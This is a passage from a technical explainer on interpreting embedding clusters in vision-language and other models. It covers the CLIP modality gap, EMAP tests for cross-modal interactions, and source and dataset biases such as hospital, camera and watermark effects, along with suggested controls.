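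Their explanation depends on matches that the model can't get right. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.80 to its own caption and 0.90 to a wrong one. With only these two captions and τ = 0.01, the penalty is log(1 + e¹⁰), or about 10. If the differences between all similarities shrink tenfold, the wrong caption still ranks first, but the penalty falls to log(1 + e), or about 1.3. For an image whose own caption ranks first by the same margin, the penalty rises from almost 0 to 0.3. Shrinking the differences still lowers the total penalty as long as there are no more than 27 such images for each error. Giving all captions nearly the same similarity to an image packs them together at a distance from it, which produces a gap.

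These accounts are compatible, since different cones can create a gap at the start and a low temperature can maintain it or create one where none existed. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including insufficient training and an imbalance of information between images and captions. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained 30 combinations of image and text encoders on each of two datasets and found that a larger text encoder tends to leave matching pairs further apart. Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) in the text encoder brought them closer again. The layout of a joint plot therefore depends partly on training choices unrelated to which concepts the model learned.

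### Why separation is weak evidence against shared concepts

Take two photographs and their captions, and place them on a plane where the horizontal position depends on modality and the vertical position on content. (This ignores the fact that CLIP's vectors all have length 1.)

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Soup photograph | 0 | 0 |
| Pie photograph | 0 | 0.4 |
| Soup caption | 0.82 | 0 |
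| Pie caption | 0.82 | 0.4 |

The soup photograph is 0.82 from its own caption and 0.91 from the pie caption, so a search for its caption succeeds. The same holds for the pie. But the pie photograph is closer to the soup photograph than either caption is, at a distance of only 0.4. K-means with two clusters separates the photographs from the captions. The silhouette score is 0.54 when the points are labeled by modality and -0.20 when they are labeled by dish. A plot of these points would suggest that the model has no shared concept of soup, even though it matches every photograph to the correct caption.

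Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* that a constant offset between modalities inflates the distances that clustering depends on, but mostly preserves the order of candidates, which is all that matters when searching for a match. The offset is close to constant in practice. Matching pairs from MSCOCO were 1.15 apart on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. When the researchers searched CLIP's embeddings of images and captions together for the vectors closest to a text, they found only texts.

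In their most direct test, they only shifted the matching pairs together in a trained model of videos and text. The V-measure, which scores from 0 to 100 how well clusters agree with known classes, rose by 17.5 points, while the search results barely changed. So the classes were already present in the vectors, but the gap between video and text had kept the clustering algorithm from finding them.

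They also trained models with a new loss that pulls matching pairs together and spreads the midpoints of the pairs apart. On MSCOCO, this reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.03 and raised the V-measure from 13.0 to 23.6, but search accuracy fell from 74.6% to 70.3%. A model trained at a fixed temperature had a gap of only 0.12, yet its V-measure was still 13.0. Closing most of the gap had not improved the clusters, so the new loss may have improved them partly by rearranging the content.

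Medical collections are especially likely to split by modality. In *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026) measured how narrow a cone the embeddings occupy by the length of their mean vector, which is near 0 for evenly spread directions and 1 for identical ones. For CLIP's image vectors, this length was 0.97 on a set of chest X-rays and 0.69 on a set of everyday photographs. Squaring these figures gives the average cosine similarity between two images, about 0.94 for the X-rays and 0.48 for the photographs. Because the X-rays are so close together, even a moderate gap between modalities would dominate a joint plot of X-rays and reports.

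### Why mixing is weak evidence for shared concepts

If someone removes the gap in the soup and pie example and swaps the two captions, the soup photograph coincides with the pie caption and the pie photograph with the soup caption. The modalities then mix perfectly in the plot, even though each photograph is matched with the wrong caption.

Mager and colleagues found a milder version of this in a real model. They fine-tuned CLIP on MSCOCO with the standard loss at a low and a high temperature, and with a modified loss they call xNCE. xNCE swaps the image and text vectors in some pairs before the comparison, so the loss also contrasts images with images and texts with texts. The table includes zero-shot classification, where the model assigns a photograph to the class whose name has the most similar text vector.

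| Training | Distance between means | Modality classifier accuracy | Own caption ranked first | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, τ starting at 0.01 | 0.88 | 99.98% | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Standard loss, τ = 0.7 | 0.02 | 50.1% | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| xNCE, 1% of pairs exchanged | 0.12 | 74.3% | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| xNCE, 50% of pairs exchanged | 0.05 | 54.0% | 75.2% | 46.3% |

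The models in the first and last rows would produce very different joint plots, but they find the right caption almost equally often. The high-temperature model mixes the modalities best but is by far the worst at matching them.

Mager and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect 80 kinds of object from the vectors. On images, the classifiers' average precision was 70% with the high-temperature model and 18% with the low-temperature one. The mixed space made broad categories easier to detect but lost details that matching requires. A plot of the mixed modalities doesn't show either change.

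Reports that closing the gap improves performance are also hard to read as evidence of shared concepts. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) works out why such changes help on some tasks and hurt on others. In zero-shot classification, subtracting Δ from an image vector v changes its score for class c from v · t_c to

$$v\cdot t_c-\Delta\cdot t_c$$

where t_c is the text vector of the class name. The second term is the same for every image, so the shift only gives each class a fixed bonus or penalty. That may correct a bias towards certain classes or introduce one. In a search over images and texts together, the gap direction sorts candidates by modality, and removing it can improve the ranking of matches from the other modality. Removing random directions doesn't have this effect.

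Restrepo and colleagues tested whether narrowing the gap between image and text vectors helps classification. They moved the two sets of vectors towards each other by varying amounts, rescaled them to length 1, joined each pair end to end and trained a linear classifier on the joined vectors. Partly closing the gap improved performance across their datasets, but closing it completely was sometimes slightly worse. A linear classifier with a constant term can absorb any fixed shift, so the gains must come from the rescaling or from the course of training, and they don't show that shared concepts had been hidden by the gap.

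Even when a model matches images and captions well, the matching can miss information that each modality contains. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) showed CLIP synthetic scenes with several objects and asked it to choose between two captions, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle" and the same caption with the colours swapped. It was right 50% to 56% of the time, where chance was 50%. But in two-object scenes, linear classifiers trained on the image vectors alone identified a given object's attribute correctly 95% to 99% of the time, and those trained on the text vectors did so at least 99% of the time. Both the image and text vectors encoded which attribute belonged to which object, but the similarity between them barely reflected this.

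A claim that images and texts share concepts needs a measure of matching, such as how often an image's own caption ranks first, compared with the rate when the captions are shuffled. A claim that the modalities mix should be tested by the share of same-modality neighbours in the embedding space, as with Chari and Pachter's mouse cells. To look for clusters of content, it makes sense to examine the images and texts separately before comparing them.

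### Projections made for two modalities

t-SNE and UMAP treat an image–text distance like any other, so the gap tends to dominate their plots. Ye, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *ModalChorus*, designed a projection for this situation, the Modal Fusion Map. It starts with three tables of distances: between images, between texts, and between images and texts. Dividing each table by its own mean makes the average image–text distance equal to the other two averages, which removes the overall effect of the gap before the drawing begins.

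A small neural network then learns to assign each vector a position in the plane. It is trained to make the distances in the plot correlate highly with those in the tables, with extra weight on image–text distances. Training also penalises cases where a text is closer to the first of two images in the embedding space but closer to the second in the plot. Ye and colleagues added this penalty because CLIP search depends more on the order of the candidates than on the exact distances.

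The comparison of methods used random sets of 500 MSCOCO images plotted together with 80 category names. Trustworthiness measures the extent to which a dot's neighbours in the plot are true neighbours, and continuity measures how well true neighbours stay together in the plot. Both have a maximum of 1, and the averages below use 30 neighbours.

| Method | Trustworthiness, image–text | Continuity, image–text | Trustworthiness, same modality | Continuity, same modality |
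|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal Fusion Map | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.876 | 0.912 |
| Data Context Map (an earlier method for joint plots) | 0.939 | 0.943 | 0.848 | 0.894 |
| t-SNE | 0.929 | 0.930 | 0.910 | 0.901 |
| PCA | 0.918 | 0.930 | 0.730 | 0.818 |

The Modal Fusion Map is the best of these for relations between images and texts. But even PCA scores above 0.91 on them, which leaves little room for differences, and a baseline with shuffled category names would make the scores easier to judge. The map also can't show whether the modalities overlap in the embedding space. Its first step equalises the average distances, so overlap in the plot is largely a product of the method. Like any two-dimensional plot, it is limited in how many neighbours it can keep.

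The map is better suited to finding leads. Ye and colleagues describe a user who notices on the map that images generated for "waterlily pond by Monet" lie close to the word "bridge". ModalChorus, the program that contains the map, can then place the images along a line by their cosine similarity to "bridge". These similarities are calculated in the embedding space, so they can be used to check the lead without relying on the projection.

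### Additive models and cross-modal interactions

Joint vectors from a fusion model have no modality gap, but it can be hard to tell which input a cluster follows. Photographs of soup usually come with captions about soup, so the joint vectors for these pairs could form a cluster because the model uses the photograph, the caption or both. The original pairs alone aren't enough to tell which.

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model additive if its score for a text t and an image v is the sum of a part that depends only on the text and a part that depends only on the image:

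$$f(t,v)=f_T(t)+f_V(v)$$

In an additive model, changing the photograph changes the score by the same amount whatever the caption. A cross-modal interaction is any effect that doesn't fit this form, which means the effect of the photograph depends on the caption.

Their method, EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection), removes the interactions from a trained model's scores. It runs the model on every text in a test set paired with every image, then averages each text's scores over all images and each image's scores over all texts. A pair's new score is its text's average plus its image's average, minus the average of all the scores. Hessel and Lee prove that the result is the additive model closest to the original scores, measured by squared error over all text-image combinations.

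Two small examples show how this works. In the first, the scores are 0, 1, 1 and 2.

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Caption B | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

For caption B with photograph 2, EMAP gives 1.5 + 1.5 - 1 = 2, the original score. The other three scores also stay the same, so the model is additive. Switching from photograph 1 to photograph 2 adds 1 with either caption.

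In the second example, the score is 1 when the caption fits the photograph and 0 when it doesn't.

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Caption B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Here every new score is 0.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5. All the variation came from the interaction between the caption and the photograph, so neither predicts the score on its own.

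Scores can be additive even if only one input matters. For example, if caption A scores 0 with both photographs and caption B scores 1 with both, the scores are additive but depend only on the caption. Both photographs have the same average score, 0.5, which shows that the choice of photograph has no effect here.

### What EMAP found

Hessel and Lee first checked that EMAP lowers accuracy when a task depends on interactions between the two inputs. They built an artificial task whose answer depends on the product of the inputs. A neural network solved it with 99.0% accuracy, which fell to 53.8% after EMAP, close to guessing. They then applied EMAP to LXMERT, a fusion model from 2019, on two sets of questions about images. The designers of both sets had balanced them so that neither the image nor the question is enough on its own. For tasks without such balancing, Hessel and Lee used the best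 of several models that can use interactions.

| Task | Measure | Constant answer | Full model | After EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images (VQA2) | Accuracy | 23.4 | 70.3 | 40.5 |
| Questions about images (GQA) | Accuracy | 18.1 | 60.3 | 41.0 |
| Intent of Instagram posts | AUC (ranking quality) | 50.0 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Sentiment of tweets, larger dataset | Accuracy | 66.2 | 80.9 | 80.7 |
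| Popularity of Reddit posts | Accuracy | 50.0 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| How image and text relate in tweets | Weighted F1 | 17.2 | 53.4 | 51.0 |

Removing the interactions lowered scores on the balanced questions by 19 to 30 points. Among the seven unbalanced tasks, it caused a noticeable drop only on the last one in the table. On the other six, the full model and its additive version also chose the same answer more than 95% of the time.

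On the sentiment task, a simple additive model reached 76.1% and a more flexible one reached 80.9%. The flexible model kept almost all of its lead after EMAP removed interactions between text and image, so its advantage came mainly from handling each input better on its own. Comparing the two scores would not have shown this. Clusters of positive and negative tweets in such a model's joint vectors could likewise look very clear even if the model used no such interactions.

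A model can have interactions even if EMAP barely changes its accuracy. Suppose the score is 1 for caption B with photograph 2 and 0 for the other three combinations. EMAP changes the scores to -0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, all four decisions stay the same, even though the original scores contained an interaction. Hessel and Lee found that when each input has a single yes-or-no feature, additive models can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules, all except "the features match" and "the features differ". With three features per input, they tried more than five million random rules and found none that an additive model could reproduce perfectly. So additive models fail at most complex reasoning across inputs, but such reasoning mostly didn't improve accuracy on the unbalanced tasks.

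Hessel and Lee suggest several reasons, including that models may need more data to learn interactions. They also say that EMAP describes one model on one dataset, not what the task requires. Their figures are from 2020, so they don't show how much current fusion models rely on interactions.

Later work added other ways to measure interactions. In *Vision-and-language Or Vision-for-language?*, Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) remove all or part of one input and examine the model's predictions. *Beyond Additive Fusion* presents a training method that first learns each input's contribution, then uses combinations of two or three inputs to correct the remaining errors. In *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues object that existing measures handle only two modalities, need labelled data and depend on how well the model performs.

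*MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same definition of an interaction but measures it with derivatives. In an additive model, the effect of a word is the same whatever the image, so the second derivative with respect to the word and any part of the image is zero. For the word "birds" in a caption, the second derivatives were largest for the birds in the photograph. The measure can miss interactions in a network made only of linear steps and ReLU, because the second derivatives of such a network are zero almost everywhere. *MultiViz* also applies the measure to single numbers in the layer before the output, which people in a user study then tried to name.

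### Testing which input a cluster follows

These definitions suggest three tests for a cluster of joint vectors. Researchers have published parts of each test, mostly for predictions, scores or single features, so applying the tests to whole clusters often goes beyond the published work.

#### Clustering each modality alone

If the text vectors alone produce a cluster with the same members, the images may have added nothing. But the images alone might produce the same cluster too, so the match doesn't prove the images were irrelevant.

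Published work comes fairly close to this test. Benhammou and colleagues, for example, compared joint vectors with image features. Koishigarina and colleagues examined images and texts separately, but trained classifiers with known labels rather than looking for clusters.

#### Swapping one input

Swapping the images or texts in pairs can separate inputs that normally occur together. A researcher keeps the text of each pair in the cluster, replaces its image with one from outside the cluster, and runs the model again. The new vector counts as staying in the cluster if it is closer to that cluster's centre than to any other cluster's centre. The researcher then repeats the procedure with the original images and new texts.

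| New image, same text | Same image, new text | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | Leaves | The cluster follows the text |
| Leaves | Stays | The cluster follows the image |
| Leaves | Leaves | The cluster needs both inputs |
| Stays | Stays | Either input is enough, or the cluster takes in almost anything |

The share of pairs that stay in a cluster needs a baseline, which is the share of random pairs that land there. If 60% of random pairs land in a cluster and 60% of the pairs containing a particular text do too, that text does not make a pair more likely to land there.

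The robot model that Wulff and colleagues studied would be a good candidate for testing whether clusters follow one modality. If each task has its own instruction, a cluster that seems to represent an action might represent only the instruction's wording. Running the model on the same camera images with a different instruction would help show which one the cluster represents.

EMAP already runs models on swapped pairs, and Frank and colleagues use a similar method in which they remove one input. The published results for both methods concern the model's predictions. The test of whether the vectors stay in their cluster follows from the definitions.

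Mismatched pairs can also be unlike anything in the training data, so a vector might fall outside its cluster because the combination is strange. Plausible replacements reduce this problem. If the caption is "lunch at my desk", for example, it is fairer to replace a photograph of soup with one of a pie than with an X-ray.

#### Removing the interaction and clustering again

When a cluster needs both inputs, the swap test doesn't show whether they interact or simply add up. EMAP can help, because Hessel and Lee's proof also covers outputs with many numbers. Their experiments use the scores for each possible answer, but the same averages can be taken for each number in a joint vector. The researcher replaces the vector of each original pair with its additive version and runs the clustering algorithm again. If the cluster disappears, it depended on the interaction. This use of EMAP follows from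 the proof, but Hessel and Lee did not try it.

If the cluster survives, it may still correspond only to a combination of one kind of caption with one kind of photograph. If an additive model receives two kinds of each, its joint vectors form four groups at the corners of a parallelogram, one for each combination. A cluster of soup photographs with angry captions could therefore appear in a model that never relates the two. Someone might name it "complaints about soup", although the model has only added a photograph vector to a caption vector.

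Some published plots can't contain interactions. The plot of averaged vectors in the chest X-ray study is an example, because an average of two separate vectors is additive (rescaling it to length 1 would introduce only a weak interaction). Whatever separates the groups in that plot was already present in the X-rays, the reports or both.

Running the full grid of combinations takes a lot of compute, since 500 pairs require 250,000 runs of a fusion model. For larger datasets, Hessel and Lee recommend repeating the procedure on random samples of about 500 pairs. A small cluster may have only a few members in such a sample, so a researcher would have to deliberately include more of its pairs, which changes the averages that EMAP subtracts.

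## Clusters that come from the dataset

A cluster can also come from the choice of inputs. Suppose a model represents the brightness of photographs perfectly along one direction, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with no gaps. A researcher tests it on photographs of unlit cellars, with brightness between 0 and 0.1, and of snowfields, with brightness between 0.9 and 1. The vectors form two tight clusters with a silhouette score of about 0.96. These clusters exist in the embedding space itself, so a clustering algorithm run on the vectors will find them and a significance test will confirm them. But the gap between them comes from the choice of photographs, and adding pictures of ordinary rooms and streets would fill it without any change to the model.

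Standard image collections often have such gaps because their designers choose separate categories. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, has one class for cars and another for large trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) ran k-means on CIFAR-10 vectors from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and the clusters matched the ten classes 75% of the time. The vectors clearly distinguish the classes, but without pickups in the dataset, we can't tell whether the model separates cars from trucks sharply or would place pickups smoothly in between.

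Merging several sources adds further differences. Captions in one source may follow the template "a photo of a ..." while those in another are copied from product listings, so text vectors may group by template. Sources also differ in watermarks, resolution, file compression and the number of near-duplicates, such as successive frames of one video. Any of these differences could have contributed to each dataset forming its own cluster in the plot by Pandolfo and colleagues.

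### Sentences that group by source

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how far such differences can mislead people about what a model represents. BERT is a text-only language model from 2018 and is tiny by current standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer models.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" examines 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. The paper represents each sentence by the 768 numbers in BERT's final layer at the marker that opens the input. A UMAP plot of these representations showed four separate groups, one per source, even though two of the sources came from Wikipedia. A linear classifier also easily told most of the sources apart, so the separation was not just a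 product of UMAP.

Next, they studied single neurons, each of which supplies one of the 768 numbers. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences with the highest value in each source. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In the novels, characters pulled things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one source would have found a clear concept for this neuron, but the concept would have depended on the source.

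Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences to find out how common this was. They knew each set's source, but not whether it contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a random weighting of all 768 numbers), or ten drawn at random.

| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
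| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning. The random draws show that the annotators weren't seeing patterns everywhere, although some found them far more readily than others. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

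Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the layout of the space. Similar sentences lie close together, and each source occupies its own region. The sentences farthest along any direction within one source therefore come from a small neighbourhood of similar sentences, but that neighbourhood differs between sources. To test this, they measured how much the similarities among a direction's top sentences overlapped with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference supports the explanation, but both values are so low that the explanation may not account for every pattern. The most isolated 1% of Quora questions took 48% of the top places, but the illusion persisted without them, so unusual sentences were not the main cause.

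#### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model might represent a concept such as mathematics. If the concept is global, one direction leads to more and more sentences about mathematics from any starting point. If it is dataset-level, a direction does this only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie. If it is local, sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

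They looked for such directions by counting words. For each neuron, they sorted a source's sentences into fifths by the neuron's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. A random ordering would produce such a trend 1.7% of the time. Within a single source, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed one, but only 1.9% did so in all four sources. Most of these directions were therefore specific to a dataset.

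About 1.6% of the combinations were global, though, meaning they rose in all four sources or fell in all four. If the sources were unrelated, we would expect only about 0.06%, given the rates within each one. The words that changed most consistently were very common ones, such as "can", "is" and "are", which are very different from song titles.

A cluster in a plot of one dataset could come from any of these three kinds of concept. Distinguishing them requires examples from other datasets, and even a varied dataset may not include what a neuron responds to most. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) constructed artificial inputs that activate BERT's neurons as strongly as possible. The best real word for each neuron produced only about 3% of that activation. But the artificial inputs lie outside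 the region that real words occupy, so the model may never receive anything like them in use.

### Images that reveal their source

Large image collections also differ enough for a network to tell them apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to identify whether an image came from YFCC, CC or DataComp. YFCC consists of photographs from Flickr, and the other two come from the wider web. The network was right for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers, all with a background in machine learning, averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. When Liu and He instead split one collection into three at random, accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%.

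That network was trained with source labels, but an embedding can encode which dataset an image came from even without them. Liu and He froze a model trained on ImageNet without labels and trained a linear classifier on its vectors. The classifier identified the source dataset correctly for 76.2% of the images.

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), a different team from the one behind SCALEX, studied which kinds of information in an image reveal the dataset it came from. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, they reduced the images to one kind of information at a time and trained a new classifier on each version.

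| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| A one-sentence description by a vision-language model | 63.8% |
| The pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The average colour | 48.5% |

The average colour helps because the YFCC photographs are darker than the rest. The descriptions contain no pixels, so their 63.8% result is good evidence that the collections differ in content.

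Saleknia and Sabokrou emphasize resolution more. The three collections contain images of different sizes, and resizing them all to 224 pixels leaves traces of the original size. When the researchers gave trained classifiers meaningless textures 100 pixels wide, a common size in DataComp, the classifiers assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. Other classifiers, trained on only the detail that resizing destroys, reached 88% to 89% accuracy, higher than with the original images. This second result is weaker evidence, because the lost detail includes the edges of objects, and classifiers can reach 73% from outlines alone. Content and resolution probably both contribute.

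A classifier can identify sources that don't appear as separate clusters in a plot. With DINOv2, a linear classifier named the source 67% of the time, but when Saleknia and Sabokrou ran k-means on the same kind of vectors, the three clusters matched the sources only 40% of the time, or 47% when they applied UMAP first. They conclude that clustering is the better measure of differences in content because, without labels, it tends not to pick up technical traces. In one test, they mixed images with sharpened, enlarged copies of the same images. A linear classifier told the originals from the copies 77% of the time, while clustering did no better than chance.

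This reasoning works only when the technical traces are small compared with the differences in content. Saleknia and Sabokrou limit their claim to photographs from the web. In medical images, the traces are often larger.

### Hospitals in tissue images

Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, which changes its colour and texture. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 image patches of five cancer types from five medical centres. They drew one t-SNE plot per model and coloured it once by cancer type and once by centre. For most models, the centres formed the clearer clusters. With Phikon-v2, a dot's position was enough to identify its centre almost perfectly. Someone who had coloured the plot only by cancer type would have seen some clustering and might not have checked whether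 the patches also clustered by centre.

They also measured this in the embedding space. For each patch, they found the 50 nearest neighbours and computed, over the whole dataset,

$$R=\frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same centre}}$$

If 30 of the 50 share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, R is 0.75. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2.

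Multimodal models vary just as much. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) used 621 slides of skin tumours from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. In t-SNE plots, PLIP, a dual encoder trained on pathology images and text from Twitter, separated the slides by hospital, with a silhouette score of 0.686. KEEP, another vision-language model, mixed the two hospitals' slides almost completely and scored 0.028. These scores come from the plotted points, so they may exaggerate the separation, but across models they correlated strongly with the index of de Jong and colleagues, which doesn't depend on a plot.

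Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, compared two distances for each of 20,400 patches. The first was to the nearest patches of the same tissue type (tumour or normal) from another hospital, and the second was to the nearest patches of the opposite type from the same hospital. In seven of 20 models, the typical patch was closer to the opposite type from its own hospital than to the same type from another. This was true of 99% of patches in Hibou-L, the most extreme case. A nearest-neighbour classifier using Hibou-L still distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 97% accuracy, because most patches had neighbours that matched them in both tissue type and hospital. High accuracy on the intended class therefore doesn't rule out embeddings arranged mainly by source.

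### Cameras, watermarks and inserted words

Much smaller traces, such as those left by the type of camera, can also affect CLIP's embeddings. For *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) collected Flickr photographs from smartphones and other cameras. On average, 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space came from the same type of camera, compared with 53% to 59% for five other models. A t-SNE plot of the CLIP vectors showed patches dominated by one camera type.

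People may photograph different things with their phones, so this result could reflect content. To rule that out, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both types of camera, then used each photograph to search for its match from the other type. The search succeeded less often when the other candidates came from the same type of camera as the query. For some models, success fell from nearly perfect to below 85%. CLIP-type models were the most sensitive. When the researchers trained one with stronger random alterations to its images, its vectors contained less information about the type of camera.

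Writing on an image can also affect which images a model treats as similar. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, merged two collections of chest X-rays and examined why PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, treated certain COVID cases as similar. In their examples, the similarity came from text printed on the X-rays. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP's vectors made no errors on one collection but wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID in the other. General-purpose CLIP matched two photographs of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. Adding that logo to every truck photograph lowered the accuracy of a classifier of truck types from 85.0% to 80.5%, which is better evidence of the logo's influence than the examples alone.

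In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They ran each review twice, once labelled positive and once labelled negative, and subtracted one resulting vector from the other. K-means and PCA both divided these differences into two groups that largely matched the true sentiment of the reviews.

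They then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The two groups now followed the added word, and their match with sentiment fell to chance (50%). A classifier trained with sentiment labels still worked well, so the vectors still contained sentiment, but it was no longer the most prominent difference between them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a similar experiment in which normalising the vectors separately within each cluster removed the effect of the added word. The first principal component then followed the intended label.

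Few datasets contain out-of-place words like "banana", so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural addition, a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The main clusters matched Alice's opinion rather than the review's. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, they changed only the wording of the instructions, and this affected how visible the clusters of true and false answers were. A template shared by some of the captions in a collection could have similar effects.

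### Controls for source effects

Take a cluster that seems to represent soup. Each of the following controls compares it with what a different explanation would predict.

| Control | Result that favours "soup" | Result that favours another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Soup photographs from a new source | They join the old cluster | They form a cluster of their own |
| Equal numbers of each dish from each source | Clusters follow the dish | Clusters follow the source |
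| The same size, format and caption wording for all inputs | The cluster remains | The cluster disappears |
| Clustering the raw inputs | No similar cluster | The same cluster |
| Clustering vectors from an untrained network | No similar cluster | The same cluster |

#### New data

Photographs used to test whether a cluster reappears have to be independent of the original ones. Collections with different names may share a source. DataComp and LAION, for example, both draw on the Common Crawl archive of web pages. Liu and He tried 20 sets of three collections, and the three that were hardest to tell apart included both DataComp and LAION. A cluster that reappears in both is weaker evidence of a learned concept than one that reappears in photographs taken for the test.

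#### Balancing or removing the suspected factor

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs from two websites. One supplied 450 soups and 50 pies, and the other 50 soups and 450 pies. A model that responds only to the website would produce two clusters that match the dishes 90% of the time. If the dataset were balanced to include 50 photographs of each dish from each website, the match would fall to 50%, while clusters based on the dish would remain. This balancing discards 800 photographs. If every soup came from one website and every pie from the other, balancing would be impossible without new data.

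The alternative is to keep all the data and remove the factor. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) does this for pathology models by training them further. After this training, neighbourhoods depended less on the hospital in every model tested, while the classes became only slightly less distinct. This suggests most of the class structure did not depend on stain or scanner.

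Removal is often incomplete, though. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes an earlier analysis by Kömen and colleagues of 20 pathology models, in which performance still dropped between hospitals after standardising the stain colours and correcting the vectors for hospital. A cluster that survives such a correction may therefore still reflect what remains of the factor. Correction can also remove some information about the disease if one hospital treats most of the severe cases.

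#### Raw inputs

This control applies the same clustering to simple descriptions of the inputs, such as average colours or counts of the words in each caption. If the soups already form a cluster by colour, their cluster in the embedding space is not evidence of a learned concept. The model may still have learned one, but showing this requires examples where a dish has a colour typical of a different dish.

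*Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a variant that cuts a small, seemingly blank patch of background from each photograph and tests whether the object can be predicted from the patch alone. If the predictions are more accurate than chance, something in the dataset other than the objects reveals their classes.

#### An untrained network

An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights, so any structure in its vectors comes from the inputs and the architecture. Liu and He trained a linear classifier on vectors from a random network and got 6.7% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where guessing gives 0.1%. With vectors from models trained on images without labels, accuracy was 68.0% and 76.7%. A fair test of a cluster therefore compares it with the untrained network's result, which can be far above chance.

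A network trained on different data is a stricter baseline. Grisi and colleagues included a version of DINOv2 trained on ordinary photographs instead of pathology slides. Its vectors still identified tumours with 92% accuracy and the hospital with 91%. Clusters of tumour and normal tissue are therefore weak evidence that a model learned anything specific from pathology slides. But seven of the 20 pathology models identified the hospital with at least 99.9% accuracy. Training on slides may have taught these models to represent the hospital more clearly than training on ordinary photographs would.

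### Source clusters as learned features

A cluster that follows the source may still reflect something the model learned, though not the concept named in the caption. Liu and He trained networks only to identify an image's source, yet the networks also learned something about objects. When their vectors were tested on ImageNet, accuracy was 27.7% after training on three sources and 34.8% after six, compared with 6.7% for the random network.

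The source may also coincide with a concept people would recognise. Saleknia and Sabokrou examined the images whose cluster matched their source. The CC images mostly showed people and interiors, the DataComp images products and graphics, and the YFCC images landscapes and streets. CLIP assigned 84% to 86% of each group to its expected theme. The researchers had picked the themes after looking at images from the same groups, so a fresh sample would be a fairer test. Still, "outdoor scenes" is probably a better name for the third group than "YFCC".

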